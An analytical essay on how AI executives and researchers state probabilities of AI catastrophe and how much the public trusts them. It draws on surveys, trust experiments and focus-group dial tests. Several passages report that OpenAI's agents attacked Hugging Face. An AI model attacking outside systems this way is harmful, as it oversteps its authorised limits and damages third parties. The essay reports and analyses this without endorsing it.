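Someone who puts the chance of a disaster at 10% should expect to look like an alarmist nine times out of ten. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Millions of people were seeing an estimate like this for the first time.

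Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Inside a lab, Axios explains, a probability of catastrophe can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. To outsiders, it sounded more like Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

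### Chance, ignorance and disagreement

Some uncertainty comes from chance. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a developer who found errors in 3% of 10,000 answers still can't tell a user whether the next answer she gets will contain an error.

Other uncertainty comes from gaps in knowledge. A newly trained model either can or can't help someone make a biological weapon, but the developer's tests may have missed the ability. Better tests would reduce this uncertainty, which researchers call epistemic.

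Experts can also disagree about what the evidence means. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

Speakers often present what they don't know as if it were a matter of chance. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about half and compares it to a coin toss, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Studying a coin doesn't change its 50% chance of landing heads, but Irving's estimate could change a lot if researchers learned how to check a model's actual goals. A listener who takes the comparison literally may conclude that nobody can do anything about the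 danger, a belief Amodei attacked when he objected to "grim cosmic dice".

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Many scientists and officials worry that admitting uncertainty reduces public trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the live BBC News website with 1,531.

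In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text with a number in it, such as an estimate that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. One group saw only the number. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was some uncertainty and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the number on a seven-point scale was 4.52 for the number alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. The difference between the first two averages could be due to chance.

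The table gives the pooled results of the four online experiments. Each effect is the difference, in standard deviations, from people who saw the number alone.

| | Numerical range | Vague sentence |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Some loss of trust in the number is appropriate, because readers should rely a little less on an estimate that could be off by 70,000. Speakers mostly fear that audiences will trust them less, but giving a range had almost no effect on trust in the speaker. This held even for migration statistics, a divisive subject in Britain. People with positive and negative attitudes to immigration reacted to the uncertainty in much the same way. On the BBC site, readers who saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% with a range from 3.7% to 4.1% noticed the uncertainty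 but trusted the number and the statisticians as much as other readers did.

Doubling the width of the range didn't make the unemployment figure seem clearly less certain, perhaps because readers didn't know what a normal range would be. This may not be true of probabilities, since people know the scale stops at 100%.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a vague statement that the number was uncertain lowered it by 0.26. Only the vague statement lowered trust in the people who produced the number, and by just 0.12 points.

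Their second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, is more relevant to AI because half the participants read a forecast. The forecast was about 591 COVID-19 deaths a day in the coming week, and some readers also saw the range, 371 to 1,081. Seeing the range did not reduce trust in the forecast or its source. Kerr and colleagues also found no case in which admitting uncertainty increased trust.

Averages can hide opposite reactions to a range. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes older studies of environmental risks in which 25–49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence. Kerr and colleagues cite an American study in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number.

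These experiments apply only partly to extinction risk. Kerr and colleagues distinguish direct uncertainty, which concerns the number itself, from indirect uncertainty, which concerns the quality of the evidence behind it. Their numbers came from hospital data and epidemiological models, and the experiments varied only direct uncertainty. The main weakness of extinction estimates is the evidence behind them. The results are a reason to prefer "between 10% and 20%" to "nobody can be sure", but they don't show how an audience would react to "this is my gut feeling".

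False certainty can also reduce trust later. Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, describe a randomised trial on COVID-19 vaccines in which a government representative lost trust when a vaccine worked less well than announced. He lost less trust among people whose first message had admitted uncertainty. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, the report of that trial, acknowledges that the uncertain message contained both a range and an explanation, so the trial can't show which one reduced the loss. The finding is a warning both to executives who promise that everything is under control and to those who predict a giant botnet within a year.

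### "Could", "unlikely" and "meaningful risk"

Gretton and Mastroianni found several studies in which words such as "might" and "could" had no effect on trust in the speaker. Leaders can therefore use these words without losing trust, but they convey very little. Van der Bles and colleagues found that even weaker hedges did almost nothing. Readers who saw "an estimated 116,000" thought the number was no less certain than readers who saw "116,000" did.

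People think they understand words such as "likely" and "unlikely", but they differ considerably in what they take them to mean. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, tried to solve this by giving the words fixed meanings. In its reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. When the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues showed lay readers sentences from these reports, the readers took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numbers beside the words helped.

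The IPCC's likelihood scale would be awkward for extinction risk. It labels a 10% chance "very unlikely" and an 11% chance "unlikely". People ordinarily use both terms for outcomes they can safely ignore, but a 10% chance of everyone dying is too serious to ignore.

*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September, as seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". One listener may take "meaningful risk" to mean 2% and another 40%, and "the very near term" could mean six months or five years. Axios quotes another statement by Christiano that also has no number but is more useful, because it tells the audience what would have to change. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust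 alignment.

### What the leaders' numbers refer to

A probability is hard to interpret without knowing the event, the period it covers and the conditions it assumes. AI leaders often leave out the event and the period, which weather forecasters routinely include, as in "a 30% chance of rain in Leeds tomorrow".

Amodei gave his best-known figure on stage in September 2025, when Jim VandeHei of Axios asked for his p(doom), shorthand for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". He left no room for a mediocre outcome, and he didn't define "badly", which could mean anything from a long economic depression to human extinction.

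Journalists decided for themselves what Amodei meant by "really, really badly". TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* described the outcome as "a society-ending disaster", and a year later Axios cited the figure alongside estimates of human extinction. Fortune (2023) had quoted Amodei putting the risk that "this will go wrong" at "maybe 10% or 20%". He may have become more worried between the two interviews, or he may have meant a different kind of failure.

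The Blaze quotes Musk's remark that there may be "only a 20% chance of annihilation". Musk named the event but gave no time period or condition. The same column describes Hinton's 10–20% as a risk of extinction over the coming decades. Hinton has warned against taking such numbers seriously. Axios reports that he told CNN that anyone who estimates them is "really just making a wild guess".

Hubinger was the most specific. Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes his post, in which he specified the event and the period his estimate covered and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". According to GDN Online, he also called the risk from existing models "low", so his estimate concerns future systems.

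| Speaker | Figure | Event | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Missing | Missing |
| Musk | 20% | "Annihilation" | Missing | Missing |
| Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | Coming decades | Missing |
| Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Next decade | Missing |

The empty last column matters for policy. One of the comments published with Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that some optimistic forecasters probably expect governments to restrict AI before it becomes dangerous. If so, citing their low numbers as a reason not to regulate would be circular.

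*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* handles this much better. It asked 272 experts to estimate, under two scenarios, the chance of a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030, such as one causing more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to produce a catastrophe if everyone carried on as usual, but only five if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. An audience can learn from this that experts are worried and think precautions would help. The examples of catastrophe aren't ideal, because a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count the same as a million deaths.

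The period a probability covers is equally important. A 10% risk over ten years is roughly 1% a year if the risk is the same every year. If *p* is the annual risk, the chance of getting through ten years is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 0.9 gives *p* = 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 0.0105.

If the same yearly risk continued until 2100, the total risk would be about 54%. If the 10% covered the whole period until 2100, the yearly risk would be only about 0.14%. Two speakers who both say "10%" can therefore disagree about the yearly risk by a factor of seven. Constant risk is also an unrealistic assumption for Hubinger, given what he thinks of today's models. If there were no risk for the first five years, the remaining five would need a risk of about 2% a year to reach 10%.

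The period a probability covers also gets lost easily. A summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives Hubinger's estimate as a chance of more than 10% that AI could wipe out humanity "this decade", though the article itself correctly says "within the next decade". Hubinger's period runs until 2036, while the 2020s end in little more than three years. A 10% chance over that shorter time is about 3% a year, triple the original rate. Coxon had talked about the end of the decade without giving a number, so the summary seems to have combined his date with Hubinger's probability.

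### One survey, several headlines

Leaders who don't want to rely on their own guess can cite a survey, but they still have to choose which of its figures to use. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 1,321 AI researchers surveyed in 2023 estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

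The median and the mean of the same survey can both be correct and still give different impressions of the risk. Suppose five researchers answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 63%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%, but the mean is 16.2% because one answer is far higher than the rest. A speaker who wants to reassure people can say that at least half of the researchers put the risk at 5% or less. One who wants to alarm them can say that the average estimate is about one in six, the odds of Russian roulette. Both speakers would be telling the truth, but their audiences wouldn't learn that the answers ranged from 1% to 63%.

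The wording of the question also affects the estimates. Another 661 researchers estimated the chance that an inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Their median was 10% and their mean 19.4%. Every catastrophe caused by uncontrollable AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI, so the narrower event can't be more likely, yet it received the higher mean estimate. Different people answered the two questions, but the gap between the means is larger than chance would normally produce. Mentioning a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. AI Impacts runs the survey, and its *FAQ* acknowledges that framing affects answers and explains that the team keeps asking several versions for that reason.

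AI Impacts ran a newer edition of its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. SMARTmania reports a mean of 18% and a median of 10% from 1,489 answers, and says only about a tenth of the people contacted replied. According to Hanania, a quarter of researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more.

A speaker who says the typical researcher's estimate has doubled since 2023 would mislead the audience. The mean on the general question rose by less than two points from 16.2%. When people answer in round numbers, a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%, and one version of the question already had a median of 10% in 2023. The researchers also answered long before AI agents attacked Hugging Face, so the new edition isn't evidence of what they think now.

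Other groups give very different numbers, and a leader can find a source for almost any figure between about 5% and 50%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites users of the forecasting site Metaculus, who in March 2026 put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI responsible for about three percentage points. The Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed averaged 50.5% before hearing the speaker, though Kestin and Soares had told them to assume that companies would continue largely unimpeded.

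### Should a leader give a number at all?

One reason to state probabilities as numbers is that words are vague. If "meaningful risk" can mean 2% or 40%, a speaker who says "about 10%" tells the audience more. A number also lets people compare AI with other dangers. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* of the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues concludes that giving the public numerical uncertainty is "fine".

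Numbers also make it possible to check how accurate a forecaster is. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, describes how the Forecasting Research Institute collects specific forecasts about AI from experts, experienced forecasters and the public, then measures their accuracy over time. Its catastrophe question concerns the death of at least 10% of the world's population, which is much easier to interpret than "doom".

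A probability estimate may not need to be very precise to be useful. Another comment published with Hanania's article argues that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same policy of reducing the risk by a few orders of magnitude. If that's right, the audience mainly needs to know whether the speaker means one in ten or one in a million.

Critics reply that the numbers seem better founded than they are. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* notes that they "sounded precise" although the predictions contain few details. In the same article, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that scientific claims must be falsifiable.

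Khlaaf is right that no single outcome can refute Hubinger's forecast. If everyone is still alive in 2036, he can say he had thought that more likely. But a dry day doesn't refute a forecast of a 10% chance of rain either. We trust weather forecasters because it rains on about a tenth of the days when they say 10%, and we have no such record for extinction forecasts. Scoring people on nearer events, as the Forecasting Research Institute does, is a partial substitute, though someone who predicts next year's AI capabilities well may still be very bad at predicting extinction.

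The more serious problem is that the percentages lack a basis. Listeners know percentages from medicine leaflets, where they come from trials, and may assume that AI risk percentages rest on similar work. This also weakens the case that AI Impacts draws from the experiments. If a numerical range keeps people's trust better than an admission of ignorance, people could trust a guess given as a range more than they should.

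A probability stated alone also leaves out the reasoning behind it. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Scripps News that a superintelligent system might trick a person into building and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, thought such a project would probably fail, because biological parts have to come together in the right order and at the right temperature. Lay readers can follow these arguments and form some view of them, which they can't do with a figure like "10%".

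On balance, I'd expect numbers to do more good than harm when the speaker says what they refer to and where they come from.

An executive could say, "I think there's a 5% to 20% chance that AI kills most people by 2036 if companies carry on with no new laws. Nobody can calculate this, so it's my own judgement, and some good researchers would put it below 1%. I'd lower my number if outsiders tested every model before release." This takes about 20 seconds to say, but nobody has tested a statement like it on an audience.

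### When experts contradict one another

Mentioning other researchers in that statement carries a risk. Gretton and Mastroianni conclude that audiences often react badly to disagreement among experts, and worse than to margins of error. In one study, people who read conflicting messages about whether red meat causes cancer trusted scientists less than people who read consistent ones. The loss of trust was greater when researchers or their evidence disagreed than when a single source changed its advice.

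Claiming an expert consensus instead of admitting uncertainty is risky, and in AI the claim would also be false. In a study of environmental policy, stronger agreement among experts raised support among people who trusted scientists but lowered it among people who didn't, perhaps because they suspected collusion.

Preparing the audience for uncertainty may help. People lost less confidence in experts when COVID-19 guidance changed if they had first read that changing advice is a normal sign of scientific progress. But a reminder within the message itself may not be enough. Spanish participants read a message about a flu outbreak that admitted uncertainty and reminded them that nobody has perfect knowledge of health risks, and they still trusted the health ministry less than people who read a confident message. The reminder may need to come before the uncertain message, or from someone else.

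The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, shows one way to describe the disagreement. Its first edition, in January 2025, set out three positions on loss of control: some experts find it implausible, some think it likely, and some think it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Axios reports that the 2026 edition judged today's systems incapable of causing it, which makes clear that the dispute is about future systems. But readers can't tell from "some experts" how many hold each view. The report could add the quartiles from the researcher survey: a quarter of respondents say 1% or less, and a quarter say 25% or more.

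Experts who disagree about the probability may still agree about what to do. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. A leader can report that result without committing to a probability. A Canadian experiment modestly supports this approach. Participants read that experts disagreed about the danger of a fictitious micro-organism in tap water, and they trusted the government marginally more when it called the micro-organism a potential risk and recommended precautions.

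## Whom does the public believe about AI risk?

Psychologists divide a speaker's credibility into expertise (how much the audience thinks the speaker knows) and trustworthiness (how honestly the audience expects the speaker to report it). In a classic experiment published in 1951, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave American students identical articles with different named sources. For example, they attributed an article on whether atomic submarines were feasible either to J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, or to *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper. The net share of students who moved towards an article's position was 23% when the source was credible and about 7% when it wasn't.

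Four weeks later the gap had closed, apparently because students remembered the argument better than its source. Later researchers found this delayed effect only under certain conditions. If it occurs with warnings about AI, someone who dismisses Altman's warning as salesmanship may find the same idea reasonable a month later.

In 1978, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken distinguished two reasons audiences can distrust experts. Audiences may think that experts' backgrounds have distorted their views, or that experts know better but are saying what suits them. People can suspect AI executives of both, because executives spend their days with people who believe AI will transform everything, and they own shares whose value depends on investors believing it too.

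Both suspicions weaken when a speaker says something his background and interests wouldn't predict. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster and colleagues, a convicted criminal who argued for giving prosecutors more power persuaded students at least as well as a prosecutor did. When the criminal argued for giving prosecutors less power, he persuaded hardly anyone. So the persuasiveness of an executive's warning about AI depends heavily on whether the audience sees it as an admission or as a sales pitch.

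### Is an executive's warning against interest?

When AI executives warn about their own products, they seem to be speaking against their commercial interest, since airlines don't advertise the chance of a crash. Critics reply that these warnings promote the products by implying that they are powerful. They argue that software that could take over the internet must be extremely capable, and that a bank that wants to automate its back office may be more impressed than alarmed.

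Critics also suspect companies of inviting rules that only large companies can afford to follow. When Altman asked Congress in 2023 for an agency to license the most capable models, he was proposing a requirement that OpenAI could meet more easily than a start-up could. That October, the computer scientist Andrew Ng said that large companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source models. LeCun, who then worked for Meta, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of trying to capture the regulators. Ng and LeCun had interests of their own, since Ng runs an AI investment fund and licensing would have made it harder for Meta to give its models away.

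The critics' best example is Musk, who in March 2023 both signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and incorporated his own AI company.

*Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) provides some evidence about business more generally. It covers 348 organisations that both answered a questionnaire and submitted a text to the European Commission's consultation on its AI law between 2020 and 2021. A language model scored each text's concern about safety from 0 to 5, and the researchers compared this score with the concern the organisation reported in the questionnaire. Business associations expressed more concern in their public texts than in their questionnaire answers, with an average gap of +1.0. The gap was smaller or negative for public authorities and several other groups.

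Batzdorfer and Santagiustina suggest that a company may play up a risk to look like the responsible leader of its industry, and they name Anthropic as a salient example. A company might also talk about risk so that it looks less careless if something goes wrong later. But they rightly decline to treat the gap between text and survey scores for safety concern as a measure of strategic intent. The two scores had a correlation of only 0.03 across all the organisations, so they probably measured different things. A trade association writing to a regulator about AI risk will naturally discuss that risk, and what trade associations wrote in 2020 is weak evidence of what Amodei believed in 2026.

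Political spending by people in the industry fits poorly with the suspicion that they want heavy regulation to crush smaller rivals. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the investor Marc Andreessen have put tens of millions of dollars into the American midterm elections, to elect AI-friendly candidates and lobby for light regulation. But this spending also makes OpenAI's public position harder to believe, since Altman told the Security Council that governments should make the most important decisions. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* mentions that Anthropic also backs a political group, Public First Action.

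### What have the warnings cost?

Frightening the public is also a risky way to advertise AI. An opinion piece in IPS Journal points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were still losing money despite valuations close to $1 trillion. To justify those valuations, they need more customers, government contracts and permits for data centres, all of which depend partly on public goodwill. Distrust also tends to produce stricter regulation, as banks found after 2008. This is good reason to think that an executive who only wanted to sell AI would talk about its benefits, such as helping to cure cancer, rather than its dangers.

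The more direct reply to the critics is that some people have lost money by warning about AI risk. Insincere speakers are less likely to copy an act that loses them money than to copy a speech, which costs them nothing.

Delayed releases are the usual example of evidence that AI companies are sincere about risk. Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it had trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and had used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and took most of the market. The delay probably cost Anthropic a great deal, and it can hardly have been a publicity stunt because the company said little about it at the time. But the account is Anthropic's own, and outsiders can't tell how good the product would have been in 2022. OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back GPT-2 is weaker evidence of sincerity, because it brought the company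 worldwide attention and delayed a model that had little commercial value.

Employees who resign provide cleaner evidence because they have no product to advertise. Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, risking shares he said made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares of people who refused. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is another example. People who leave can still gain fame or a book contract, but most could have earned more by staying.

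When speakers make a sacrifice to give a warning, it is evidence that they believe the warning but little evidence that it is true, since people have given up careers for beliefs that turned out to be wrong. The evidence suggests that executives who stay in their jobs have mixed motives. Altman was writing about the end of the world in 2015, before OpenAI had anything to sell, so his fear probably didn't start as marketing, though it could still be useful to him now.

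### Losing trust and winning it back

Slovic argued in 1993 that trust is easier to destroy than to create. He asked students to imagine 45 news events about a nuclear power plant near their homes and to rate how much each would raise or lower their trust in the people who ran it. Bad news, such as officials covering up a safety problem, had much larger effects than good news, such as a year without an accident.

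He offered several explanations. Bad events are visible and specific, whereas safety mostly consists of nothing happening. People also give bad events more weight and find sources of bad news more believable than sources of good news. Once people distrust an institution, they avoid it or interpret its actions in the worst light, so it gets few chances to prove them wrong.

If the point about bad news holds, people will believe an AI executive more readily when he says that AI is dangerous than when he says that his company has the danger under control. He could therefore easily raise alarm that he is then unable to calm.

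Only one of Slovic's good events raised trust strongly. In that event, a board of local citizens and environmentalists monitored the plant and had legal authority to shut it down. Recent proposals for AI would give monitors much less authority. Neither Amodei's embedded evaluators nor the outside auditors in the White House Accord would have the power to halt anything.

Later studies suggest that the size of the asymmetry depends on what people already thought. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) cites research from 2002 in which people who already trusted an industry judged new information about its companies more favourably. AI companies mostly face audiences who already distrust their industry.

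The polls don't clearly show Slovic's pattern, in which trust is lost faster than it is gained, for AI. According to Gallup (2025), the share of Americans who trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, or about five points a year. It then fell four points to 27% in 2026 (Gallup, 2026), a fairly similar rate. Among people aged 18 to 29, the share fell more steeply, from 30% to 20% in one year, while the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. National averages are a rough test of the theory because they combine the effects of hundreds of good and bad stories, most of which any given person never hears.

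### Companies, governments and scientists

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies (45% had none at all and 29% had "not so much"). Another 21% had some trust and 3% had a lot.

Opinion may have hardened as people learned who these leaders were. Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) found in April 2025 that 5% thought the people leading AI development represented their interests, 37% thought they didn't, and 54% said they didn't know enough to judge. The questions differ, so the two surveys don't measure a trend.

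Other surveys have found similar distrust. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025. TokenFeed's *Americans Trust AI Companies Less Than Almost Anything Else*, a second-hand account, reports that 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. In a 2023 YouGov poll reported in Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), 82% of voters said they didn't trust tech executives to regulate AI. The AI Policy Institute, which published that poll, campaigns for regulation, but Anthropic has no obvious reason to exaggerate distrust of companies like itself.

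The distrust extends beyond the United States. The Seismic Foundation, the group behind part of the MaxDiff study, surveyed 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, according to The Digital Speaker's *60% Fear AI Love More Than Mass Unemployment*. Seismic's press release for the survey, *On the Razor's Edge*, reports that the public doubts whether large AI labs have its best interests at heart and thinks they are "playing God". Seismic wants to mobilise people, which is a reason to read such a vivid phrase with some care.

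Americans trust the government on AI no more than they trust companies. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. A more recent AP-NORC poll, described in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), found little confidence in either political party to manage AI.

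The public trusts scientists much more. In another Pew survey in 2024, 76% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests. This figure covers scientists in general, most of whom don't work for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. People may feel differently about an AI scientist who owns shares in one, such as Anthropic.

| Speaker | Survey | What people judged | Result |
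|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Trust in them | 24% a lot or some; 74% little or none |
| AI companies | Anthropic, late 2025, as given by TokenFeed | Deciding how AI is developed and used | 15% trust them |
| Businesses in general | Gallup, 2026 | Using AI responsibly | 27% a lot or some |
| US companies | Pew, 2024 | Developing and using AI responsibly | 59% little or no confidence |
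| US government | Pew, 2024 | Regulating AI effectively | 62% little or no confidence |
| Scientists in general | Pew, 2024 | Acting in the public's best interests | 76% at least a fair amount of confidence |

Rows that use different questions can't be ranked precisely against each other, because someone may trust her bank to use AI sensibly and still not want the bank to decide how AI develops.

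Trust in scientists also varies by party. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 Americans in October 2025 and found that Republicans and Democrats saw AI as about equally risky for society but differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. Warnings from scientists may therefore make AI risk more partisan than it is now.

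Eom and colleagues also grouped people by how much authority they grant to science. Among those who grant it the most, 75% supported AI research, compared with 50% of those who grant it the least. But the two groups were almost equally likely to call AI very risky for society (48% and 53%, respectively). The people most inclined to believe a scientist might therefore accept a warning about AI but still reject a call to slow the research.

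People in some other countries trust their governments more than Americans do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that people in Southeast Asia were the most confident in their own governments to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans were more sceptical. IPS Journal cites the Edelman Trust Barometer, in which 39% of Americans trusted their government to do what is right, compared with at least half of respondents in South Korea, India, Nigeria and Sweden. A South Korean minister can probably reassure the public about AI in a way that an American official can't.

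### Distrusting a speaker but believing the warning

Most of these questions ask how people expect a speaker to behave, not whether they believe what the speaker says. Someone can think Altman is greedy and still believe his warning that AI could escape human control. They might even find the warning more convincing because of the greed, reasoning that someone so keen to make money wouldn't admit to a problem that didn't exist.

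The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. If 74% distrust the AI executives who warn of this danger, at least 47% must both distrust them and share the concern. The poll can't show where the concern came from, but it does show that low trust in executives hasn't led people to dismiss the danger as a sales pitch.

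Distrust of AI companies may make people worry more about AI, because a dangerous technology is more frightening when its developers seem careless. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports on a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which many Americans lacked confidence in AI companies to regulate themselves, and most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. Since people also have little trust in the government on AI, they seem to see federal involvement as the less bad option.

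Using a nationally representative American survey from 2023, Bullock and colleagues found that people who trusted the government more were more likely to support slowing AI development or banning some AI systems, while those who trusted AI companies more were less likely to. The survey can't show that trust caused either view, since someone who dislikes regulation may come to trust companies for that reason.

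When an executive asks for regulation, the listeners who trust him most are therefore the least inclined to want it, and most of those who already want it don't trust him. His warning could be valuable if it persuades those who trust him to support regulation, but focus groups held in the summer of 2026 give some reason to doubt that it does.

### Dial tests with conservatives and liberals

The research firm Engagious tested messages about AI risk on conservative and liberal men and women in two rounds of dial tests, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes the results.

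In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run the companies that make the technology, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

Before the second round, the full extent of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents became known. Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the attack and why it was worrying. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Participants who had thought the future dangers were conjecture or scaremongering now found them plausible.

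The result for conservatives is a little surprising, because Gallup found that Republicans trust businesses on AI more than other political groups do. Bullock and colleagues' results suggest that this trust may itself be the reason, since people who trust companies to handle AI well have less reason to believe it will end in catastrophe, even when a company's own chief executive says so. Dislike of the speakers is a weaker explanation, since Musk had worked for Trump's administration and many conservatives admire him. But the script used all three names together, so the effect of naming Musk alone is unknown.

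Engagious recommends a message in four steps:

1. Start with present problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy.
2. Describe the Hugging Face incident as an emerging problem.
3. Move on to future dangers, including people who use AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, and AI that threatens humans by itself.
4. Propose specific rules.

The six rules were Department of Energy tests of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting, a "kill switch", stronger export controls on chips, freedom for states to pass their own safety laws if Congress does nothing, and more say for citizens over data centres. Participants in the first round supported all six whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A leader who only wants support for testing or incident reporting may therefore not need to convince the audience that AI could cause extinction.

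Conservatives accepted these measures grudgingly and preferred them to "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservative men feared that American rules would leave China unconstrained, and most of them wanted a binding international agreement.

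Engagious also tested a script that made the optimistic case for AI. Participants didn't believe many of its claims about health, food and economic growth, or that AI would solve the energy problem it creates. They also rejected the idea of AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. People evidently distrust promises about AI as well as warnings, although the industry's own writers might have produced a better script.

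The comparison between the rounds is suggestive at best. Dial tests use small groups, and Engagious gives neither the number of participants nor any scores. It also changed several things between rounds. The second script acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction and Hollywood, which may have disarmed people who were about to say so. Participants responded by naming films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*. The second script also dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users had rejected because they didn't think it was happening to them. Its replacement, that AI is dehumanising, did much better. Any of these changes could have made the audience more receptive to what followed.

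Even if the Hugging Face story accounted for most of the effect, the test compared testimony with an event, not one speaker with another. The story also depended partly on a company's word, because OpenAI itself had revealed what its agents had done. Such an admission is clearly against the company's interest and is harder to dismiss as advertising than a prediction is.

### A scientist or a journalist?

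To measure how much the speaker matters, researchers have to keep the message the same and change the name attached to it. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, did this with messages about AI's effects on the environment. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to a control group or to one of four short texts. The positive texts described how AI can save energy, and the negative ones described how much electricity it uses. Each text came from either a scientist or a journalist.

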